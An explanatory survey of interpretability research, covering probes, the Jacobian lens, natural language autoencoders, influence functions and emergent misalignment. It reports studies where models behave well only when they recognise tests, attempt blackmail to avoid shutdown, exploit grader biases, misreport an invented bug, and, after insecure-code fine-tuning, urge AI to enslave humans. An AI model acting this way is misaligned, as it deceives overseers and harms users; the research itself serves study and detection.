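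The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. In the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They did this without a list of the model's features or a diagram of the circuit that recognises tests. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) drew on this case, in which a simple change to the activations worked better than complex methods.

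The DeepMind team uses "proxy task" to mean a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince researchers that they were closer to that goal. The team came to this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It improved how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features, but did not learn what any particular level of error meant. The team learned more from practical tasks. For example, it predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, and found that this was mostly false.

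The team recommends trying prompts, probes, steering and the model's written reasoning before anything more complicated. One reader objected that great discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The team accepts work driven by curiosity as long as the results are eventually tested on a task, and it does not say that ambitious work should stop. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of that work is probably dead. How much this matters depends on the deadline, since a company that must decide next month whether to release a model cannot wait for a complete theory.

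### A linear probe worked by hand

A readout turns an activation into a score, a list of words or a sentence without tracing the whole computation. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents a text as a test, and the activation has only three numbers.

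1. Record the activations on some known tests and on some ordinary texts. Let the averages be (3, 1, 2) for the tests and (1, 1, 1) for the ordinary texts.
2. Subtract the second average from the first to get the weights: (2, 0, 1).
3. Score both averages. The tests get 2×3 + 0×1 + 1×2 = 8, and the ordinary texts get 2×1 + 0×1 + 1×1 = 3. Put the threshold halfway between, at 5.5.
4. Score a new text. An activation of (2.5, 4, 1) gets 6, so the probe classifies the text as a test. An activation of (1.5, 0, 2) gets 5, so the probe classifies it as ordinary.

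The weights also give a direction for steering, which means adding a pattern to the activations or subtracting one. Subtracting half of the weights (2, 0, 1) from the activations (2.5, 4, 1) leaves (1.5, 4, 0.5) and lowers the score from 6 to 3.5. The researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 in a similar way, on a much larger state.

Probes take little compute, but each one detects a single property chosen in advance and needs labelled examples. A probe can also detect something that accompanies the property instead. If all the tests in step 1 were multiple-choice, it might detect multiple-choice questions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) adds that a probe may recover information that the model encodes but does not use. If the later layers in the example read only the second number, the probe would still work, but subtracting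 its direction would not change the output.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary by scoring every word against the state at a middle layer, as the model does with its final state. It needs no labelled examples and can produce words the researcher did not think of.

The logit lens can work because much of what a middle layer adds to the residual stream is still there at the end. It works less well in earlier layers, because a model can represent the same thing differently from one layer to another. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a prompt that Sonnet 4.5 completes with "red" after identifying the planet Mars. The lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the later layers, but it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in layers before the 58 per cent point of the model.

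An older correction, the tuned lens, trains a separate map for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. On the Mars prompt, it showed "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model. Because it had learned to predict the answer, it showed the answer in place of the step that led to it.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, instead measures how small changes in a middle layer affect the final one:

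J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ,t is the state at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the final state at the same token or a later one. The derivative is a table that shows how much a slight change in each number of the middle state changes each number of the final state. The researchers averaged this table over many pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. W_U contains a list of numbers for each word, norm rescales the state, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ left the state unchanged, the formula would be the logit lens.

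The earlier example shows the difference. Its lists were (1, 0, 1) for "Rome" and (1, 1, 0) for "Paris". Leaving the rescaling aside, suppose the state at a middle layer is (1, 1, 0).

1. The logit lens gives "Rome" a score of 1 and "Paris" a score of 2, so it reads "Paris".
2. Suppose that, on average, the later layers keep the first and third numbers as they are, and turn each unit of the second number into two units of the third.
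3. J_ℓ then maps (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 2).
4. The J-lens gives "Rome" a score of 3 and "Paris" a score of 1, so it reads "Rome".

The derivative on a single text reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word and how the model uses the concept in that text. Averaging across texts is meant to keep only the general tendency. The average also includes effects on later tokens, since a model may use a concept several words after first representing it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, attributes most of the method's measured advantage over the logit lens to these later tokens.

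Once researchers have computed the average, reading a layer takes one matrix multiplication. However, the J-lens can only represent concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Readouts from roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise, and the researchers can't make sense of some readouts from later layers.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

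Each word has its own J-lens direction, which researchers can use to change an activation as well as to read it. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" component for an "ant" component, the model answered "6".

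On 50 prompts with one such unspoken step, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap might change the answer directly, if the "spider" direction already contains some of "8". To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model represents the spider before it computes the number of legs.

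The researchers also tested whether many computations read the same representation. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" in the same way on different prompts made the model name China's capital, language and continent. Over 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which the J-lens had shown only faintly. The model may handle small numbers in another way, or the J-lens may have the wrong directions for them.

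Another experiment used passages in Spanish. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", some answers changed and others did not:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after the insertion of a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

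The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts for all four tasks. The model used this representation to name the language or to reason about it, but not to write in it. The researchers found the same pattern on eight passages.

### Less than a tenth of the variance

Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a small number of J-lens directions. They typically found about 25 of these directions active at once, which together never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. Variance depends on squared length. If the J-space part of an activation has length 1 and the rest, at right angles to it, has length 3, the J-space accounts for 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

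The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into its J-space part and the remainder, and gave both the same strength to find out which part matters. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. Swapping the J-space part put a different item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder, which held about 93 per cent of the variance.

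That result is partly built into the method, because the J-lens finds directions that affect which words the model outputs. The result for unspoken steps is more surprising. Swapping the J-space part changed the final answer in 61 per cent of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the J-space part fixed, the answer changed in only 6 per cent of trials. Most of the remainder's effect on the answer had therefore passed through the J-space.

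They also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to near zero. The model still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and classified sentiment about as well as before. On school mathematics problems, the removal did much less damage when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately.

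A training experiment on Haiku 4.5 also tested this idea. The researchers interrupted unfinished tasks, asked the model to reflect on which principles applied, and trained it only on its reflections. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to report on the work of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. On a scale where 0 means admitting the invention and 1 means presenting the bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection brought it back up to 0.22. In a second test of honesty, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement.

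### The comparison with the brain

Gurnee and colleagues borrowed the idea of a workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run without awareness, and a person becomes conscious of information when a shared workspace makes it available to all of these processes. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has any subjective experience.

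Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They helped develop global workspace theory and suggested some of the paper's experiments, so they know the subject well but have a stake in the comparison. They were particularly struck that the structure had emerged from training rather than being built into the model.

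They also describe several differences. Information enters the brain's workspace abruptly, in an all-or-nothing way, and they wanted to know whether this happens in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues later gave the model artificial mixtures of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, the state switched sharply to one country or the other.

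Capacity is harder to compare. People can hold three or four items in working memory, far fewer than 25, but many of the 25 directions seem to be facets of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any one point. The brain also keeps its workspace active through loops of connections, whereas a language model runs through its layers once for each token. Claude also has no body, and a conversation does not change its parameters. Because of these differences, Dehaene and Naccache think we should be cautious about drawing parallels with the human mind.

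The outside reviewer considers the comparison with the brain the least interesting of the paper's claims, but was persuaded by the evidence that a model keeps intermediate results in a form that many of its computations can read. That claim could be true and useful even if the resemblance to human consciousness turned out to be superficial.

### Replications and the J++ lens

The reviewer also reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. But on some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so those prompts provide weaker evidence for a separate intermediate step. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

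*J-Lens*, a forum post about GPT-2, reports a failed replication. On one measure, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers, whether the experimenters averaged over 30 texts or 150. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts, but they found that ten were enough to beat the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5, so the number of texts probably does not explain the failure. GPT-2 is an old and very small model, and Gurnee and colleagues say it is unknown whether small models have the same kind of workspace.

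Other researchers have worked on reducing the noise in the readouts. *R-lens* changes how errors pass backwards through the model when the derivatives are computed, and this gives clearer words in the early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) combined this with a better way of averaging and called the result the J++ lens. The original average gives every token position equal weight, so a few noisy positions can distort it. For example, if nine positions give a derivative of 1 and a tenth gives 41, the average is 5.

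The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate derivative for each cluster, and learns a weight for each. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that produce poor readouts. A final filter removes spurious words. In tests, the J++ lens found the model's intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this as preliminary work.

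### Describing an activation in sentences

A list of words leaves out how the words are related. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could describe two very different events. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes an activation in ordinary prose. It uses two further copies of the model under study:

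1. Run the original model on a text and save its activation at one token.
2. Give the activation to the first copy, the verbaliser, which writes a description of it.
3. Give only the description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation.
4. Adjust both copies to reduce the rebuilding error, ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one.

The reconstructor learns by comparing its result with the original. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning, and its descriptions score higher when they lead to better reconstructions. A verbaliser that started this training without preparation wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on another Claude model's summaries of texts.

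They score an autoencoder by dividing its rebuilding error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtracting the result from 1. If the autoencoder's error is 3 and the error from guessing the average is 10, the score is 0.7. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

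The descriptions helped researchers find the cause of a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

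Researchers can also edit a description. For the couplet about the carrot that ends in "rabbit", they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between these activations to the model's state made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half of the time.

The method takes a lot of compute. It produces about 500 tokens of description for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would mean generating about 5 million tokens. Training the two copies for Gemma-3-27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

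### How often are the descriptions wrong?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the descriptions make false claims about the text at a "substantial" rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. A description of a passage about Korean history named a historical source that the passage did not mention.

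Most false claims had some connection to the text. Claims about the text's general subject were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Removing true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy for identifying individual false claims.

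Readers can check a claim about the text by reading it, but they have no equivalent way to check a claim that the model represents a user as dishonest or plans to mislead a grader. The verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, is itself a language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming those themes by other methods.

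A description with a high reconstruction score can still leave out the part that determined the answer. The J-space accounted for at most a tenth of the variance, yet much of the model's silent reasoning passed through it. A description that missed the J-space but captured everything else perfectly could score 0.9.

### Does the model represent that it is being tested?

A model may recognise a test without saying so. Both the J-lens and the autoencoders have produced evidence of this.

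In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for these and related words. After that, the model openly said it was being tested in 3 per cent of responses, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7 per cent), up from 0 of 180.

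If the tests resembled real use, 180 clean tests would put an upper bound of 1.7 per cent on the failure rate, by the 3/*n* rule. The experiment suggests that they did not, because part of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But 7 per cent is not the rate to expect in real use either, because the researchers also removed the directions for words such as "experiment" and "testing", which the model may need for other purposes. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused because it judged blackmail to be wrong.

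Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. For each transcript, they picked 50 tokens of the response at random and had another model judge whether the description of any of them mentioned a test. At least one description did in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never said it was being tested. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. Anthropic reports less than 1 per cent for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

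With 50 descriptions checked per transcript, if one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5 per cent of transcripts would contain at least one such mistake. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that errors are rarer than this, at least on that kind of text. Some of the SWE-bench descriptions mentioned the benchmark by name, which shows that the model had recognised a familiar format, but not that it behaved differently as a result.

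The researchers also checked whether the measure changed as expected. Adding a direction associated with being tested made the descriptions mention tests more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same in every case. These checks support comparisons between sets of transcripts, but they do not show that a figure of 26 per cent measures how strongly or how often the model suspects a test. On the blackmail test, the method detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, partly because the method sampled only 50 tokens of a response several thousand tokens long.

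Both methods can also reveal things unrelated to tests. Researchers trained one model to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded it. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, whereas the logit lens showed neither. Without seeing the model's training data, automated auditors with a natural language autoencoder found its hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools.

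### Present, computed and used

In the spider example, the J-lens shows that "spider" is present, and the swap shows that the model uses it, but neither shows how the model got from "spins webs" to "spider" or from "spider" to "8". According to the outside review, the J-lens finds a model's variables but not the algorithm that computes them. Researchers need something like an attribution graph to find the steps in between.

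A readout does not show that the model is using what appears in it, either. In the Spanish experiment, the same word was present in all four tasks, and only the swap revealed that two of them did not depend on it. Conversely, the J-lens showed no numbers while Claude was counting characters to place its line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. Swapping them during ordinary line-breaking had no effect. So a monitor that read only the J-space would have missed the character count, which the model was using the whole time.

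Gurnee and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour could escape notice in the same way if the model had practised it until it became automatic. A monitor could also raise false alarms. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails about the affair, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail". The model may have been considering blackmail, or it may have recognised that someone had written the emails to tempt it, and single words are not enough to tell which.

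*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who judge their tools by results on a task will keep whatever beats a simpler method, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. It also argues that natural language autoencoders fail because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and because the description may be invented. The Russian answers are a counterexample, since the descriptions led researchers to a real fault that they could confirm in the training data. They could check this because the fault had left evidence outside the model, which a hidden intention might not do.

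## The view that explanations should start from behaviour and training, not components

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott believe most interpretability research starts at the wrong level. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that a language model is a complex system, like the weather or an organism, and that people will understand it better through its large-scale patterns than through its neurons and circuits. Other researchers have explained a model by the task it learned, the texts it learned from and the character it seems to play.

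### The argument from complexity

A complex system has a huge number of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections, and the whole does things that no part does. Scientists who study such systems usually look for higher-level patterns. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution. People often can't explain their own decisions, such as why they took one parking space and not the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore see no reason to assume that a model reasons in steps that a person could follow.

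They also argue from size. The weights of a current model fill terabytes, more than a billion times the size of the paragraph or so that a person can take in. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short account must therefore leave things out, and it tends to omit the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

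This is a good argument against any short explanation meant to replace the model, but most explanations have a narrower purpose. An engineer can calculate the pressure in a tank from the temperature, the volume and the amount of gas, without tracking individual molecules. That works because the molecules are interchangeable and their differences average out. A rare phrase, however, may activate a few particular neurons, so averaging over neurons can lose the rare cases. Higher-level accounts can lose them too. "The model is playing a villain" is much shorter than a circuit diagram, but it is even less useful for predicting which prompt will lead to which harm.

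The essay also cites the field's record, including a 2021 study of the model BERT in which a neuron seemed to respond to one clear pattern in one set of texts but a different pattern in another. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from such research "roughly nonexistent". That judgement was harsh in May 2025 and is harder to defend now, because readouts have helped Anthropic trace Claude's unwanted Russian answers to faulty training data.

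They instead recommend representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks has worked on this method, so he has a stake in it. It is close to the probes and steering that Nanda's team at Google DeepMind recommends trying early, so the practical disagreement is smaller than the essay's title suggests.

### Human categories and the model's own

A short account of a model has to use concepts that people already have, and the model may not divide things up in the same way. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) use Anthropic's Dallas experiment as an example. Researchers grouped the features by hand into clusters with labels such as "Texas" and "capital", so the neat chain from Dallas to Austin is partly the researchers' own work. Drawing on the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, Pafla and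 colleagues warn that people may impose their categories on a system and then mistake them for discoveries about it.

They also question whether such an account would help the people who use a model. In one of their examples, a clinic decides whether a patient with chest pain needs to see a heart specialist the same day. A simple rule adds 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised level of troponin in the blood and 0.5 for an age over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is clearly another cause. The patient sees the specialist if the total is at least 2. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace scores 1.5. If the troponin result then comes back high, the score rises to 2.5, and everyone can see why the decision changed. A chatbot in the same clinic gives fluent reasons, but when the doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it replies that this depends on the overall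 picture.

Experiments on a model's internals answer part of this objection. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model output "Sacramento". The swap need not have had this effect if the label were only the researchers' interpretation. But the result doesn't show exactly what the "Texas" features cover. The same team had mislabelled several addition features until it could check them against all 10,000 sums.

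The objection also applies to higher-level explanations, because "villain" and "deceptive" are human categories too. Pafla and colleagues limit their claim to chatbots in everyday use and accept that simplified accounts of a model's internals can be useful for analysis and debugging.

### Predicting mistakes from the training task

Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, so a biologist can predict that the bird has a good spatial memory without examining its brain. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied the same reasoning to language models in *Embers of Autoregression*. Because training rewards a model for predicting the next word of internet text, they predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

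Decoding a cipher is such a task, because each coded message has exactly one solution. The researchers explain the prediction with Bayes' rule, by which the best output is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The left factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the right factor measures how common that answer is as text. Suppose the true answer is an odd sentence, and a similar but wrong sentence is 1,000 times more common.

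1. A perfect decoder gives the wrong sentence a fit of 0, so its popularity makes no difference.
2. An imperfect decoder might give the true sentence a fit of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.01.
3. Multiplying by how common they are gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.
4. The wrong sentence wins, with about 92 per cent of the total.

If both sentences were equally common, the true one would have a probability of about 99 per cent. McCoy and colleagues suggest only that the model's errors should follow the same pattern as this calculation, not that the model carries it out.

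They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. To get sentences of different likelihood, they took sentences from news stories, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words. GPT-4's results included:

| Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message with each letter shifted by 13 | Likely answer: 51% | Unlikely answer: 13% |
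| Reverse a list of words | Likely answer: 97% | Unlikely answer: 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Common variant: 42% | Rare variant: 23% |
| Encode a message by shifting each letter by 13 | Likely input: 21% | Unlikely input: 11% |

GPT-4 was given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in a cipher that shifts each letter 12 places in the alphabet, and it decoded the sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Shifting by 12 is no harder than shifting by 13, but it is rarely used, whereas people on the internet use 13 to hide spoilers. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) points out that ciphers are useful here because they separate how complex a task is from how common it is.

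These models answered without writing out any reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared but returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. On one pair of tasks where its accuracy was almost equal, o1 used many more tokens for the rare version.

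Current models are far stronger than o1 and would probably get most of these short puzzles right. The prediction is about which of two cases is harder, so it can be tested only where a model still makes mistakes or has to work longer. It is still impressive within that limit, because the researchers derived it from the training task without examining any neurons.

A wrong answer can have more than one explanation at this level, though. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and a model must infer what that person believes is inside. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often answered as if the label would still fool the person. The model seemed to have memorised the usual test, but Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt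 stated that people can see into a transparent bag, which suggests that the model had failed to draw that inference. Keller and Eisenmann add that many of language models' abilities have surprised people who knew the training task, the data and the architecture.

### Tracing an output to its training texts

Influence functions are used to find the training texts that contributed to an output. They estimate how the model would change if any one text were left out of training. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, *w*, and training chooses the value of *w* that minimises half the sum of its squared differences from the examples 1, 2 and 6.

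1. The best value of *w* is the average, 3.
2. At that value, the gradient for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3. This measures how hard the example pulls on *w*, and in which direction.
3. The curvature of the total loss, which measures how strongly the examples together resist a change in *w*, is 3.
4. Removing the example should therefore change *w* by −3/3 = −1, to 2.
5. Retraining on 1 and 2 actually gives 1.5.

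The estimate has the right direction but is too small, because the example was a third of the data. With a million examples, the error would be negligible in this simple case. For a model with many parameters, the formula becomes:

change in loss on the output ≈ (gradient for the output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient for the training text)

If the result is positive, removing the text would make the output less likely. H is a table with an entry for every pair of parameters, or about 2.6 × 10^24 entries for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has found the best possible parameters, which does not happen in large models.

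Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, try to trace a model's output back to its training data. They adjust the model to make a given output more likely, then less likely, and look for the training texts whose loss changes most.

*Under the Influence* (2026) evaluated influence functions on the texts used to train language models from scratch. The texts they identified were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study. A text may score highly because it shares some other feature with the output. The results also varied with model size, the kind of property and the approximation used.

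*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how models learn grammar, and checking the estimates by retraining took about 5,700 hours of processor time. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick whichever method supports their claim. That matters in a dispute over whether a particular author's work influenced a company's model.

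### Insecure code and murderous advice

Training can also explain behaviour that no single training text contains. In fine-tuning, developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not warn of it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. But in an effect called emergent misalignment, its output also included claims that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion to hire a hitman, given to a user who had had enough of her husband.

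On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was higher for GPT-4.1, at about 50 per cent. However, the rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the figure for GPT-4o was only 6 per cent on a broader set of 48 questions.

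Betley and colleagues fine-tuned other models on secure code, on compliance with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. None of these models became misaligned in the same way. The last comparison is the most informative because only the code's apparent purpose had changed.

This fits the explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Someone who slips security flaws into a trusting user's program is more likely to be malicious than helpful. Training a model on such answers therefore shifts it towards malicious characters, who would also give bad advice on unrelated subjects such as marriage. Lindsey and Olah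 have also led much of the work on features and circuits, so they evidently don't see explanations based on character and on components as competing.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found further support in the behaviour of other models. They produced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, which gives the model only scores, without examples of bad behaviour to imitate. Some of these models referred to themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona".

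The evidence is less consistent in smaller models. When Nadaf fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When the same code was presented as teaching material, the figure was 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, although the apparent purpose should have lowered it.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes another explanation, that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an argument by Soligo and colleagues that being bad at everything is easier for the training algorithm to learn than being bad only at code. All of these accounts predict harmful answers to unrelated questions, so more examples of such answers will not show which is correct.

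### Finding the character in the activations

To look for the character inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both versions on 44 questions that might bring out misaligned answers.
2. Rank the features by how much their average activation rose.
3. Take the top 1,000, add each one's direction to the original model, and see which make it misaligned.
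4. Subtract the same directions from the fine-tuned models and see whether the misalignment falls.
5. Read the texts that activate the features with the strongest effects.

The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others concerned sarcasm or fiction, so the model seems to have moved towards a range of characters instead of a single villain.

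The same feature gave an early warning of misalignment, becoming noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad. The researchers' tests found no misaligned answers at that level. They first found them at 25 per cent bad examples for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

Nadaf looked for the characters in the Qwen model before it had any harmful training. He gave it identical responses under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects, including code and medicine. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers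 misaligned.

This is strong evidence that fine-tuning uses something the model already had. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on, which may be part of why it worked. Nadaf tested only one model.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such features back to the kind of text they might come from. In four open models, they picked features whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery. Strengthening one of these features in Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning. Strengthening random features had almost no effect.

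They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the features. Stories about villains, domination and harmful power came near the top. If those stories had taught the model its villains, more of them might be expected to bring the villains out, so the researchers fine-tuned models on the documents:

| Fine-tuning data for Gemma 3 27B | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
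|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, tidied up as answers | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| AI-written questions and answers based on those documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| AI-written questions and answers based on random documents | 4.0% | Similar |

The subject matter clearly contributed, since random documents had a smaller effect. But the human-written text mostly made the model incoherent, so the question-and-answer format or the style of AI-written text must matter too. The web documents also came from a public collection rather than the models' own training data, which is secret. A document that strongly activates a feature did not necessarily help to create it.

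### Potts's answers to the sceptics

Chris Potts, the Stanford researcher who dismissed Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, defends interpretability in general. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he considers the claim that faithful explanations must become more complex as systems do, until the explanations are useless. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to explain.

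Part of this reply is weak, because people built the training process but did not assign functions to the neurons, and a deterministic system can still be very hard to understand. The comparison with biology is better, because researchers can record every activation in a model, repeat an experiment exactly and change one number at a time, which no biologist can do with an animal. This makes simplified accounts easier to test but does not guarantee that good ones exist, and Potts himself calls his position optimism.

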